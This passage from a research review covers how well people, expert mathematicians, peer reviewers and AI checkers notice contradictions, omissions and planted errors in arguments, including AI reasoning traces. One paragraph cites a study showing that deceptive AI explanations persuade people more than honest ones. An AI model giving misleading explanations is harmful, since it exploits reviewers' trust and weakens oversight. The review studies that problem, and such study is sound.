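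There are also reasons to expect a weaker effect. An explanation in the text can draw attention to a conflict that the reader would otherwise have missed, as the phrase "the apparent discrepancy" does. People may also be more critical of someone else's explanation than of their own. Tešić and Hahn (2023), in *The impact of explanations as communicative acts on belief in a claim*, treat an explanation as something one party offers another, so the reliability of the explainer, which is sometimes a machine, matters too. *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?* (2025) includes explanations that researchers supplied, but it is about how people change their beliefs once they face an inconsistency, and a reviewer has to notice one first.

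A fairly simple experiment could test whether a plausible but inadequate explanation makes reviewers miss a contradiction. Researchers would plant the same contradiction in three versions of a reasoning trace, one with no comment, one with such an explanation, and one with an irrelevant sentence of equal length. If reviewers missed the contradiction most often in the second version, the explanation would be the cause. The researchers would also need traces in which the explanation does resolve the conflict, to check that reviewers don't reject every explanation.

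### From students to expert reviewers

These experiments resemble reviewing an AI system's reasoning more closely than the puzzles do, because people read continuous prose about inflation or politics and had to decide for themselves which statements to compare.

In many of the studies, however, nobody told readers to look for errors. Someone reading for pleasure may notice a slip and let it go, and a pause at the vegetarian's cheeseburger shows little about how well someone would find mistakes when paid to. For reviewers, the best evidence comes from the 1982 experiment and the second experiment by Singer and colleagues, in which people had to judge consistency and still missed many contradictions. The 1982 conditions also favoured detection, because two of every three texts contained a contradiction and the students had just practised on a text with two. A reviewer whose last twenty traces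 were sound will probably search less hard.

The materials also mix consistency with coherence. Some of Singer and colleagues' inconsistencies concerned a character's traits, but a kind person can do an unkind thing, and a vegetarian can order a cheeseburger for a friend. Such sentences fit badly with the story but don't make it impossible. Most of the contradictions were between two statements. If the reactivation account is right, a conflict among three steps, like the one in the outage diagnosis, should be even harder to notice, because the reader would need to have two earlier statements active at once.

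Few of the participants were experts in what they read, and expertise should help with some errors. Van Moort, Koornneef and van den Broek (2018), in *Validation*, distinguish checking a sentence against the preceding text from checking it against background knowledge. Experts have far more background knowledge, so they should be better at spotting a false claim about a drug or a server. Knowing the subject also helps people see that two differently worded statements are about the same thing, as with host-7 and the storage server. The benefit is less obvious when two conflicting claims are each plausible.

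Experts may also be overconfident. In *Inexpert calibration of comprehension* (Glenberg and Epstein), students with varying amounts of coursework in physics or music theory read 16 texts and rated their confidence that they could verify inferences from them. The more expertise students had in a subject, the less closely their confidence in that subject tracked their performance. Glenberg and Epstein suggest that students rated how good they were at physics or music rather than how well they understood each text. *Expertise and the Illusion of Comprehension* (Jee, Wiley and Griffin, 2006) revisited this finding, which others had cited for almost 20 years as evidence that experts judge their own understanding less accurately than novices. Glenberg and Epstein's "experts" were students who had taken more courses, and were far less expert than a practising physicist.

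Training in logic might protect people from the "Hidden conflicts" effect in particular. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) points out that the participants in that research typically had no such training. When language models were given a version of the task, reasoning step by step generally improved their performance, which the paper attributes to their familiarity with formal logic. A logician who explains a conflict might likewise remember that the original rule allowed no exceptions. This is a guess about people based on results from language models, and most expert reviewers are doctors, engineers or programmers who have never studied formal logic.

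## How experts check arguments written by other people

Most participants in the reading experiments were students with little practice at looking for mistakes, whereas mathematicians and journal referees do it as part of their job. If expertise changes how people check an argument, the findings may not apply to these experts. If experts instead follow the same procedure as students and succeed more often, they should make the same kinds of mistakes but less often.

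A mathematician checking a proof judges its validity as well as its consistency, but the two tasks overlap. The mathematician may look for a counterexample to a line, which is a situation where the earlier lines are true and that line is false.

### What mathematicians do with a step they doubt

In *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, Weber (2008) asked eight mathematics professors to think aloud while they judged short proofs about whole numbers. None specialised in number theory. He told them that students had written the four elementary proofs and that the more advanced ones were the kind a mathematician might submit to a journal.

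Seven of the eight experts began by identifying the type of proof. If it started by assuming the theorem was false, for instance, they expected a proof by contradiction. One professor rejected a student's proof as soon as the student assumed the statement to be proved. If the structure looked acceptable, they went through the proof line by line.

Across all the sessions, the professors came to an assertion they could judge 225 times. They accepted 122 of these immediately and without comment, rejected 20, and couldn't decide about six. In the other 77 cases they had doubts at first but then accepted the assertion, for the following reasons:

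| What settled the doubt | Cases |
|---|---|
| An informal argument from the properties of the numbers | 33 |
| A short proof of their own | 15 |
| One example that showed why the claim holds in general | 7 |
| A search for a counterexample that found none | 6 |
| A pattern across several examples | 4 |
| A single example | 2 |
| Something else | 10 |

Formal proof therefore settled only 15 of the 77 doubts. To check that no perfect square leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, one professor squared 5, 6, 7 and 8, got remainders of only 0 and 1, tried 24 as well, and moved on. Four consecutive numbers cover every case, because the remainder of a square depends only on the remainder of the number being squared, but the professor didn't say so.

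Weber suggests two explanations for why mathematicians accept examples as a reason, even though they would never accept them in a published proof. They may see how to turn the examples into a proof but not bother to do it, or they may settle for being fairly sure. He didn't ask them how certain they were, so his results don't show which explanation is right.

The professors also differed on how carefully to check proofs outside their own area. One trusted his intuition in his own area but said he had to check every step in an unfamiliar one. Another said he would work through a proof more carefully in his own area, and would probably just believe a published proof in an area he didn't know.

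### Where experts and students look

People who think aloud may change what they do or leave out what they aren't aware of. To avoid this, Inglis and Alcock (2012), in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, recorded the eye movements of 12 mathematicians and 18 first-year mathematics students as they judged six proofs, five of them from Weber's study.

| Proof | Mathematicians who accepted it | Students who accepted it |
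|---|---|---|
| 1 (clear mistake) | 0 of 12 | 9 of 18 |
| 4 (clear mistake) | 0 of 12 | 11 of 18 |
| 6 (clear mistake) | 0 of 12 | 8 of 18 |
| 2 (disputed) | 7 of 12 | 11 of 18 |
| 3 (disputed) | 5 of 12 | 4 of 18 |
| 5 (disputed) | 6 of 12 | 11 of 18 |

Proof 1 is internally inconsistent. One line contains the number 3n(n + 2) + 1, which is one more than a multiple of 3, but the conclusion on the next line is that this number is divisible by 3. Half the students accepted this proof and none of the mathematicians did, so expertise helps people spot a contradiction between neighbouring lines of a short text.

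Experts were no better than students at accepting a sound proof. The mathematics educators Annie and John Selden, who first used Proof 2, considered it the only valid proof in their set, but 5 of the 12 mathematicians rejected it. One complained that its parts were in the wrong order and that the writer hadn't explained what they were doing. A stronger objection is that the proof, strictly speaking, leaves out 1 and 2. It should cover every positive whole number that isn't a multiple of 3, but it writes these numbers as 3k + 1 and 3k + 2 and requires 3k to be positive. The gap is easy to fix, and whether it makes the proof invalid depends on the standard applied.

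People can also reach the correct verdict for a bad reason. In an earlier experiment that Weber describes, six of 13 undergraduates rejected a flawed proof, but only two of the six had a legitimate mathematical reason. Inglis and Alcock recorded verdicts without systematically collecting reasons, so some of the students who rejected flawed proofs in their study may not have found the flaws.

Students and mathematicians took about the same amount of time. Students spent 55% of it on formulas, while mathematicians spent 45% on formulas and more than students on the words connecting the formulas. Mathematicians also moved between lines more often, about 79 times per proof compared with 53. Nearly all of this difference came from moves between consecutive lines. Inglis and Alcock think the mathematicians were looking for warrants, the often unstated reasons why one line follows from another.

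To test this idea, they counted how often readers of Proof 6 went from a line to the one before and back. Mathematicians did this 14.9 more times where a line needed a warrant than where it didn't, and students only 5.0 more times. Part of that gap may be due to mathematicians moving back and forth more overall, because six of the eight transitions between lines needed a warrant and the counts seem to be totals. But students also went back more often where a warrant was needed, which suggests that they do the same thing as mathematicians, only less often.

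Mathematicians did not make significantly more long jumps between lines than students. The proofs had nine lines or fewer, which gave them little reason to, so this result doesn't show how experts would handle a conflict between step 3 and step 40. The best evidence for an expert advantage therefore comes from comparisons between adjacent lines, but finding a conflict that spans steps 4, 9 and 15 of an AI system's outage diagnosis requires comparing steps that are further apart.

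### The dispute over skimming

Experts could handle a long argument by understanding its structure before checking the details, as several professors in Weber's study said they did. Weber and Mejia-Ramos (2011) interviewed nine more mathematicians for *Why and how mathematicians read proofs*. These mathematicians described reading line by line, relying on the authority of earlier readers, and dividing a proof into large chunks to see whether the chunks together establish the theorem.

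The mathematicians' eye movements did not suggest that they skimmed a proof before reading it closely. If they had, they should have looked at the last line early, but on average they first looked at it after 50% of their reading time, compared with 66% for students. One mathematician told the researchers afterwards that she normally scans a proof before reading it line by line, but her eye movements showed that she hadn't.

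Weber and Mejía-Ramos reanalysed the same recordings and concluded that mathematicians often did skim. They argued that an average over six proofs can hide a skim of one of them. Inglis and Alcock replied in *Skimming* (2013) that this analysis had counted stray glances as skimming. In one recording, a mathematician's eyes landed on the last line after 0.6% of the reading time and didn't return to it until 51%. Everyone's first read-through of that proof took at least about 30% of their total time.

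Both sides agreed that such short proofs might not be worth skimming, so Inglis and Alcock (2018), in *Watching Mathematicians Read Mathematics*, had ten mathematicians read research papers of 4 to 53 pages that they had chosen from their own fields. Inglis and Alcock counted a reader as skimming if the reader's attention reached the last third of the paper within the first third of the reading time. None of the ten met this criterion, although 92% of mathematicians in an earlier survey had agreed that they quite often skim a proof in a respected journal before reading it closely.

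This is good evidence, but it has limits. Participants could only page through the paper in order with the cursor keys, which made looking ahead tedious. They were also reading to summarise the paper, not to check it, though this may matter little, since Panse, Alcock and Inglis (2018), in *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension*, found negligible differences between the two kinds of reading. Inglis and Alcock also acknowledge that mathematicians may use "skim" to mean something slower, perhaps even an entire hour-long reading.

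Weber observed that professors check a proof's structure first. They can do this without skimming, because the opening line often reveals what kind of proof it is. But the dispute casts doubt on experts' descriptions of their own methods. If a reviewer says they read an AI system's argument for its overall logic and then checked the details, that is weak evidence that they did so.

### Why mathematicians disagree

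The mathematicians in both studies disagreed about Proof 3. It goes from "n × n is a multiple of 3" to "n is a multiple of 3" without explanation. The step is correct, because a prime number that divides a product must divide one of the factors, but that fact makes the theorem almost trivial. All eight of Weber's professors supplied the missing fact and then wondered whether a student should be allowed to leave it out. Five called the proof invalid, two called it valid, and one said it depended on what the student had already learned.

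Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues asked 109 research mathematicians to judge a single argument in undergraduate calculus (*On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, 2013). The mathematicians disagreed substantially. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the argument, and those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it.

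When the researchers showed mathematicians who had accepted the argument a reason that others had given for rejecting it, most kept to their verdict. This suggests that the disagreement didn't arise just because some people had missed a flaw that others saw. Inglis and colleagues conclude that mathematicians have no single standard of validity. The philosopher Giaquinto (2016) argued that the data don't support such a striking conclusion. He has a point, because people can apply the same standard and still differ on how much detail a particular readership needs.

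Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, found that 94 mathematicians strongly agreed that typical proofs by standard methods were valid, but disagreed about a proof that consisted of a picture and one that relied on a computer. The mathematicians also knew that colleagues might not share their view of the unusual proofs.

Most of these disputes are about omissions. In the 2012 study, mathematicians who doubted Proof 5 objected that it left out how its functions were defined, or that it relied on many unstated assumptions. Nobody defended the contradiction in Proof 1. Two experts who disagree about whether an AI system's argument is valid may therefore still agree on whether it contradicts itself. A study whose only question is "Is this reasoning valid?" would record only their disagreement.

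### Referees and planted errors

Refereeing a paper takes longer than judging a nine-line proof, and its success is harder to measure. Greiffenhagen, who interviewed 95 editors of mathematics journals, writes that mathematicians know the published literature contains many mistakes, and that checking whether an argument is a proof is surprisingly difficult. The best-known experiments with planted errors come from medicine.

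For *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports*, Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) took a paper that a medical journal had accepted and added eight weaknesses to it. They sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who returned a report commented on an average of two of the eight weaknesses.

The experiment was mainly about authorship. Some reviewers received the paper without the authors' names, and some had to sign their reports. Neither made a significant difference to the number of weaknesses they mentioned, and the group averages ranged only from 1.7 to 2.1. Reviewers who didn't know who wrote the paper were less likely to recommend rejection, but this result was only borderline statistically significant. The authors' names may therefore have affected reviewers' verdicts but not how many flaws they found.

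In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, Schroter and colleagues (2008) randomly assigned 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal, to a face-to-face workshop, a self-taught package or no training. They sent each reviewer three papers over the course of the study, each containing nine major and five minor planted errors.

Before any training, reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors. Across all groups, they averaged 2.71 and 3.0 on the later papers, and the training had only a slight effect. They most often reported a biased method of assigning patients to treatments, which is one of the first things people learn to check in a clinical trial.

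These figures probably understate what the reviewers noticed. Reviewers write reports to justify a recommendation, so one who has found two fatal flaws has little reason to list six more. But stopping early can't fully explain the unreported errors, because reviewers who recommended rejection reported more errors than those who didn't. Reviewers who were willing to see the paper published must also have missed many errors.

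Most of the planted errors were flaws in method, and the report of a badly designed trial can still be internally consistent. The experiments show that trained people miss most of the serious problems in a manuscript of ordinary length, but they don't measure how often people detect contradictions. The contrast with Proof 1, which every mathematician rejected, may be due as much to length and the type of error as to any difference between mathematicians and doctors.

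### Trying examples and trusting authors

Testing a step on an example, as mathematicians do, looks a lot like building a mental model. But a single situation in which all the statements are true is enough to show that they are consistent, while a single example can refute a general claim but can't prove it.

Proof 6 shows how this can go wrong. Its false step is that every number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 is divisible by a prime that does the same. The obvious first number to try is 5, which fits because it is itself such a prime, as are 13 and 17. The claim fails for 9, whose only prime factor is 3. A reader who stopped at 5 would resemble the people who accept the first model that comes to mind. All the mathematicians rejected this proof. Their eye movements can't show whether they tried 9, but one of Weber's professors described how he chose cases for a different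 claim. That claim concerned powers of 2, so he tried those first. He then noticed that his other examples were all odd, so he tried even numbers that weren't powers of 2. He was deliberately looking for the kind of number that might break the claim, which takes some knowledge of the subject.

Another professor made a mistake that we would expect from the theory. The proof had assumed that n leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, but he tested a later line with n = 8, which leaves no remainder. The mistake was harmless because the line also holds for 8. Someone who judges the consistency of a long argument this way could approve it based on a case that an earlier step had ruled out.

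Experts also rely on heuristics, such as judging an argument partly by who wrote it. Six of Weber's eight professors said they would check a mathematician's proof differently from a student's. Four of them said they would be more inclined to think a dubious-looking step was wrong if a student had written it. One called this "trusting the source". *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof* tested this by giving nine mathematicians arguments supposedly written by either colleagues or undergraduates, and found that their evaluations of identical arguments changed with the supposed author.

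Familiar patterns are harder to study. The professors accepted 122 assertions without comment, and thinking aloud can't show whether they reasoned quickly, recognised a standard move or just found the line easy to read. These silent acceptances make up more than half of all their judgements, so the evidence about how experts resolve doubts doesn't cover most of what they approve.

### What these habits assume about the author

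Trusting an author can be reasonable. When an expert can't follow a step, either the step is wrong or the expert has missed something, and the author's record helps show which is more likely. Suppose a reader gets stuck on 90% of wrong steps and 10% of correct ones. If a colleague gets one step in 100 wrong, a step that puzzles the reader has only about an 8% chance of being wrong. If a student gets one step in four wrong, the chance is 75%. So it makes sense to work hard at understanding the colleague's step, but to mark the student down.

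This only works if the reader can estimate how often the author goes wrong, and human work usually contains clues. Someone who defines their terms, handles the difficult cases and cites the right theorem has usually been careful with the rest. *On the unreasonable reliability of mathematical inference* discusses the philosopher Jeremy Avigad's account of the strategies that let mathematicians write rigorous proofs without spelling out every logical step. A reader who recognises those strategies has some reason to trust what the author left out. Human errors also tend to follow familiar patterns, such as a forgotten special case or a faulty step introduced with "clearly", and experienced readers learn to check those places more carefully.

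The experiment by Godlee and colleagues happened to break this link. The researchers took a paper written carefully enough for a journal to accept it, then added flaws. The paper still showed signs of care, but these were no longer evidence about the quality of the altered passages, and reviewers found a quarter of the weaknesses. The study had no comparison paper containing its authors' own flaws, so it can't show that the polish caused reviewers to miss the rest.

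A language model's text can show signs of care, such as defined terms, a cited theorem and a stated plan to consider special cases, even when it contains a serious error. Reviewers who assume a model makes errors as rarely as a colleague will excuse steps they should have challenged, while those who assume it makes errors as often as a student will reject correct steps they haven't understood. According to Harvard FAS, the mathematicians who run First Proof, a test of AI on research problems, have remarked on "how hard it is to check these solutions".

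## Experiments in which people look for planted flaws in AI reasoning

The mathematicians and referees in those studies checked other people's work. A few researchers have planted errors in AI reasoning and asked people to find them. The participants were online workers and people recruited in university classes, not expert reviewers, and the reasoning traces were short.

### Four versions of a moral argument

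For *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues recruited 800 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person saw one picture with a short description of a social situation, followed by an AI system's step-by-step reasoning and its verdict on whether the conduct was morally acceptable. They then said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, and rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

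An AI model wrote the sound versions, and a second model and two human annotators checked them. The researchers planted omissions by deleting a sentence that the verdict depended on and editing the surrounding text to hide the gap. They planted contradictions by rewriting such a sentence to conflict with an earlier one. They planted the third kind of flaw, which they call a hallucination, by adding a plausible detail that neither the picture nor the description supported. Annotators who checked 120 of the flawed versions found the intended flaw in 95.8% of them.

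The scenarios came from a dataset that labels each one acceptable or unacceptable. Half of the verdicts matched the label and half contradicted it. The table gives the share of participants who reported an error:

| Reasoning | All participants | Verdict matched the label | Verdict contradicted the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4% | 27% |
| Omission | 39.4% | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 55% | 82% |
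| Invented detail | 66.3% | 51% | 78% |

These figures may overstate how many people detected the planted flaws, because participants didn't have to say what the error was and may have objected to something else. If 15.5% of readers would have objected to any trace, only about 28% of the others noticed the deleted step and about 63% noticed the contradiction.

People who had just read a short argument and were asked directly about errors missed nearly a third of the contradictions. The students in the 1982 reading experiment missed only 11% of the clear contradictions in single paragraphs, but they had practised first and knew exactly what kind of flaw to look for.

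### Why a missing step is hard to see

The order of difficulty is what one would expect if people look for a single situation in which every step holds. Deleting a step can't make a consistent argument inconsistent, because any situation that fits all the steps also fits the ones that remain. A reader who builds one mental model and stops once every step holds in it will therefore accept the argument, which would be correct if the question were only about consistency.

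To notice an omission, the reader has to find a situation in which the remaining steps are true and the conclusion is false. Suppose an AI system writes that host-7 stopped responding at 2:25, so the storage server went down at 2:25. The missing premise is that host-7 is the storage server. Readers naturally imagine one machine, so they see the gap only if they think to imagine two, much as people had to split the actor-waiter-singer into two people.

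An invented detail may fit with the other steps and conflict only with the picture, so participants must have compared the text with the picture, which a reviewer who has only the trace can't do.

Heuristic theories explain the same order about as well. The researchers edited the text around each deleted sentence so it still read smoothly, whereas a sentence that contradicts an earlier one is jarring. To separate the explanations, researchers would have to plant omissions that make the text read awkwardly and contradictions that read smoothly.

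Some of the people who reported no error may also have had good reason. Park and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have found a deleted step too obvious to mention. Similarly, Weber's professors supplied the missing fact about prime numbers and then disagreed about whether its absence mattered. A reader who silently supplies "it is wrong to frighten a child" has filled the gap correctly, even if the response counts as a miss under the answer key.

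People seem to react to some gaps between a reason and a conclusion. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports how strongly people believed news headlines after reading misleading AI explanations, some of which were invalid as arguments for how the AI system had classified the headline. People believed false headlines less when the explanation was invalid. Their belief in true headlines also fell slightly, though not by a statistically significant amount. If they were simply discounting bad explanations, that belief should have risen, since a misleading explanation of a true headline is an argument against it. Perhaps an irrelevant explanation makes everything around it look less credible.

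### AI models miss the same flaws

Park and colleagues also gave the flawed traces to six AI models that can read pictures. The models caught 70–94% of the contradictions and 50–88% of the invented details, but only 30–68% of the omissions. When the researchers ran one check five times on each of 50 traces per condition, it caught every contradiction in all five runs but missed more than half of the omissions in all five.

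Performance on omissions depended heavily on the instructions:

| Instruction to the AI checker | Omissions caught | Errors reported in sound traces |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether there is a factual or logical error | 31% | 20% |
| Look for an omission, contradiction or invented detail, with definitions | 79% | 20% |
| Also check whether a necessary premise is missing | 90% | 50% |

The human participants got the first, vaguest question. Definitions might help people as much as they helped the model, without adding false alarms, but the researchers didn't test this. Guidelines for reviewers could cause the same problem as the third instruction. Every argument leaves something out, so a checker told to find a missing premise can nearly always find one.

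*MAMath-Bench* (2026), a more recent test of AI models, covers other structural flaws in mathematical reasoning. Several systems were very good at detecting wrong or repeated steps. Even the strong ones did only moderately well on missing steps, and most almost never noticed when two steps had been swapped. According to the paper, a checker can find a wrong step by looking at it alone, but has to track how the steps depend on one another to see that one is missing or out of order.

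Knowing the subject can make an omission harder to see. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI models judged technical definitions from which researchers had removed a part. One model approved an incomplete definition about memory pages but supplied the missing part in its own explanation. In 78 cases, both of the models that reason step by step accepted a damaged definition that at least one simpler model rejected. The paper suggests that the models knew enough to complete the definition but did not detect that it was incomplete. An expert reviewing a reasoning trace in their own field might make the same mistake, and a novice who has to ask where a step came from might do better, but these experiments did not test that on people.

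The problem would be worse if omissions were common, and Park and colleagues report that they are the most common flaw in real AI reasoning. They collected traces from the six models on 200 scenarios and had GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, classify the flaws. The paper reports omissions in 56–68% of traces, depending on the model. That range is probably the share of flaws that were omissions, because in a follow-up check GPT-5.2 found flaws of any kind in only 19–26% of its own traces.

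Even the smaller figure is doubtful, because with the same instructions the AI checker reported errors in 20% of the traces that human annotators had approved as sound, about the same rate as in real traces. Two annotators reviewed a sample of the classifications, with 92% agreement, so the ranking may be reliable even if the rates aren't. But the number of omissions in a trace depends on how much detail one thinks it should include. Yeadon and colleagues, for instance, wouldn't have counted an omitted derivation as an error.

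### Does agreeing with the verdict make people careless?

In the moral experiment, people who agreed with the verdict also tended to trust the system (a correlation of 0.82). People reported fewer errors when they agreed more with the verdict (−0.29) or trusted the system more (−0.45). They may stop checking once they like the answer, but correlations alone don't establish that.

The correlations can't show that agreement causes people to pay less attention, and Park and colleagues say that their findings don't show it. Participants answered the question about errors first, and reporting an error gives a person good reason to disagree with the verdict and distrust the system. Among people who read flawed reasoning, those who reported an error gave average ratings of 3.30 for agreement and 1.99 for trust, compared with 4.08 and 3.12 for those who didn't. Finding the flaw could easily have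 caused these differences. A general dislike of AI could also lead a person to report errors, disagree with the verdict and distrust the system without reading any more or less carefully than anyone else.

The verdicts provide better evidence because the researchers varied them and assigned participants at random. The verdict affects what people say about the steps. When it contradicted the label, error reports rose by 17 to 27 percentage points for every version of the reasoning, including the sound one.

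But the verdict doesn't seem to affect how well people check the reasoning. If an unwelcome verdict made people read more carefully, they should have become better at telling flawed reasoning from sound. When the verdict matched the label, people reported errors in contradictory reasoning 51 points more often than in sound reasoning. When it was the opposite, the difference was 55 points. For omissions, the difference was 27 points with a matching verdict and 21 with the opposite one. The opposite verdict mostly made people more willing to report an error, whether or not there was one. This looks like belief bias, and the search for a consistent situation doesn't explain it, at least when the steps are equally consistent either way.

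Some of those extra reports may not be mistakes. If an argument is valid and its conclusion is false, at least one premise must be false. The 27% who objected to "sound" reasoning with the wrong verdict may have correctly traced the bad conclusion to a premise they rejected. The researchers had checked those arguments for omissions, contradictions and invented details, but not for moral premises that a reasonable person might dispute.

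### Confident wording

The moral experiment also varied how certain the reasoning sounded. The researchers changed only a few words, adding "might" or "perhaps" to make a hedged version and "definitely" or "it is evident that" to make a confident one.

| Wording | Reported an error | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
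| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

Confident wording led people to report fewer errors, but it didn't make them agree with the verdict or trust the system more. A survey that measured only trust would have missed this effect.

Park and colleagues describe these percentages as detection rates, averaged over the three kinds of flaw. But people reported errors in about 58% of the flawed traces overall, more than any figure in the column, so the averages must also include the sound traces. Part of the fall from 47.0% to 40.5% could therefore reflect fewer false alarms. However, the effect was largest for omissions, which suggests that confident wording does hide real flaws.

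This result fits heuristic theories better than the mental-model theory. The word "definitely" doesn't change which situations are possible, so it shouldn't affect a search through them. Nothing in the theory predicts that the word would make people end the search sooner, though a model theorist could say that it does. The participants seem to have looked less hard at steps with "definitely", whereas experienced readers of proofs learn to look harder at a step introduced with "clearly".

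How harshly people judge a fallacy can also depend on who they are told wrote it. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), a fallacy lowered people's ratings of a comment's logic by 1.47 points when the comment had no label, 1.28 when the label said that an AI system had written it, and only 0.42 when the label named a human author. The AI label barely affected how critical people were, but the human label made them more lenient. This is mildly reassuring about reviewers who know they are reading a model's output, but less so for text that a model drafted and a colleague then signed.

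### Plain steps and structured formats

Developers can also change how a trace sets out its reasoning. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six formats, using problems in arithmetic, logic and factual research that GPT-5 had solved correctly in all six. One format is the plain text a model writes when told to think step by step. In Plan-and-Solve, the model writes a plan and then carries it out. Least-to-Most splits the problem into smaller questions, and Buffer of Thoughts applies a general template.

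The researchers recruited 50 people through announcements in university classes. For the error-finding task, each participant saw one problem in all six formats, in random order. Some of the traces contained a planted mistake, either a wrong calculation or a false premise.

| Format | Named the right step | False alarms on sound traces | Voted most helpful overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 11 |
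| Least-to-Most | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 11 |
| Several attempts and a majority vote | 30 of 41 (73.2%) | 13 of 104 (12.5%) | 0 |
| Direct answer | 15 of 25 (60.0%) | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 3 |
| Plan-and-Solve | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 13 |
| Buffer of Thoughts | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | 4 of 23 (17.4%) | 7 |

Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer formats that don't help them check the reasoning. Plan-and-Solve was the most popular format, but it did much worse than plain text on both measures. The counts are too small to support all of these claims, because Plan-and-Solve got only two more votes than plain text and the difference in false alarms was only three answers.

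The difference in localisation is harder to attribute to chance. If the two formats were equally good, a gap this large would occur in about one in 250 experiments, though six formats give 15 pairs to compare, and some are bound to show large gaps by chance. The percentages also leave out participants who missed the flaw or couldn't say where it was. Among everyone who saw a flawed trace, 21 of 24 correctly located the flaw in plain text and 12 of 24 did so in Plan-and-Solve.

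Least-to-Most is highly structured and did nearly as well as plain text, so it isn't clear that structure is to blame. A plan may cause a more specific problem because later steps repeat what is in it. A mistake can then seem to belong in two places, and a participant who picks the wrong one gets no credit. The experiment wasn't designed to test this explanation.

People noticed that something was wrong in 92–96% of the flawed traces, and format made almost no difference. These rates are far higher than in the moral experiment because the traces averaged only about four steps and the researchers planted no omissions. Participants also saw sound and flawed versions of the same solution one after another, so a number that changed between versions could reveal the mistake. A reviewer with a single trace of several hundred steps has none of these advantages.

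Participants located the flawed step 109 times, but identified the type of error correctly in only 43 of those cases. This could mean that people sense a bad step before they understand what is wrong with it, as some work on logical intuition suggests. But all 12 people who located the flaw in Plan-and-Solve chose the wrong type, which looks more like a problem with the categories than with the readers.

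Participants rated plain text the easiest format to understand (4.12 out of 5) and the one they would rely on most (4.04). They also caught the most mistakes in it, which is weak evidence against fluency accounts, in which easy reading makes people careless. The evidence is weak because the formats also differed in length and wording. Ease may also have a different effect when it comes from a clear layout rather than from smooth or confident prose.

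### What people do with a contradiction

A reader who finds a contradiction still has to decide whether to accept the answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions and answers from a fictional AI system. Half of the answers were wrong. Three of the twelve explanations that AI tools had written for wrong answers contained a contradiction, though the researchers had not planted any.

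People agreed with the wrong answer about 73% of the time when it came with no explanation, 83.3% when the explanation was consistent, and 69.7% when it was self-contradictory. Consistent explanations therefore made people more likely to accept a wrong answer, while self-contradictory ones made little difference.

The contradictions arose by chance in three particular questions, and people may have found those answers easier to doubt even without the contradictions. Settling this would require comparing how people judge a consistent and an inconsistent explanation of the same wrong answer.

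Still, seven in ten people accepted an answer that contradicted its own explanation, even though the text was under 180 words. Kim and colleagues expected most people to be able to notice these contradictions. Some participants presumably didn't notice, and others may have noticed but sided with the answer. For example, one explanation included the claim that skin contains a higher percentage of water than the lungs, followed by figures of 64% for skin and 83% for the lungs. A reader could decide that the figures were wrong rather than the claim.

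In an earlier part of the same study, the researchers watched 16 people answer questions with the help of ChatGPT. Participants who saw an inconsistency often asked more questions. One was told two different years for Tesla's first car, questioned the system for three more rounds and reached the right answer. Participants who saw nothing wrong lacked this reason to ask more, and in the first round of tasks they ended up agreeing with 9 of the 13 answers that ChatGPT initially got wrong.

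Reasoning traces may also help people more than their critics suggest. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, used naturally occurring mistakes instead of planted ones. They showed high-school graduates AI answers to university-entrance problems that were too hard for most of them to solve, with 25 people in each condition. People judged 64.5% of answers correct when they saw the full trace and 57.3% when they saw only the solution. Palod and colleagues conclude that traces persuade people whether or not the answer is right. But according to their accuracy figures, acceptance of right answers rose from 61% to 76%, while acceptance of wrong answers rose only from about 53% to 55%. Most of the extra trust went to correct answers, though both estimates are imprecise because there were so few participants.

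One of the three contradictions in the study by Kim and colleagues has the same form as the outage diagnosis. The AI system answered that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. Several participants spotted the conflict, and one worked out that the real share was closer to 50%. This shows that people can find a contradiction even when no two of the statements conflict on their own, at least in a single paragraph. It helped that the question was about a fraction, because checking a fraction requires both numbers.

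## Whether readers grasp how the steps of an AI trace depend on one another

A reviewer who finds a false step in a trace has to work out which other steps it undermines. Suppose an AI system writes at step 5 that the server's log records a restart at 2:10, and concludes at step 8 that the restart came before the 2:15 alarm. At step 20 it finds that the server's clock runs ten minutes slow. Steps 8 and 20 look compatible, because a server with a slow clock can still restart before an alarm. Only a reader who remembers that step 8 relied on the log will see that the restart happened at 2:20, after the alarm. Noticing a missing step also requires knowing what the other steps depend on, which may be one reason people missed so many of the steps that Park and colleagues deleted.

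A later step in a trace can depend on an earlier one in two ways. The earlier step can support the later one by giving a reason to believe it, which a reader can judge from the text. It can also influence the later step, meaning that the model would have written something different without the earlier one, and someone has to run the model to find that out. A reviewer checking consistency needs to know about support, but researchers have mostly measured influence.

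### Deleting a step to see what changes

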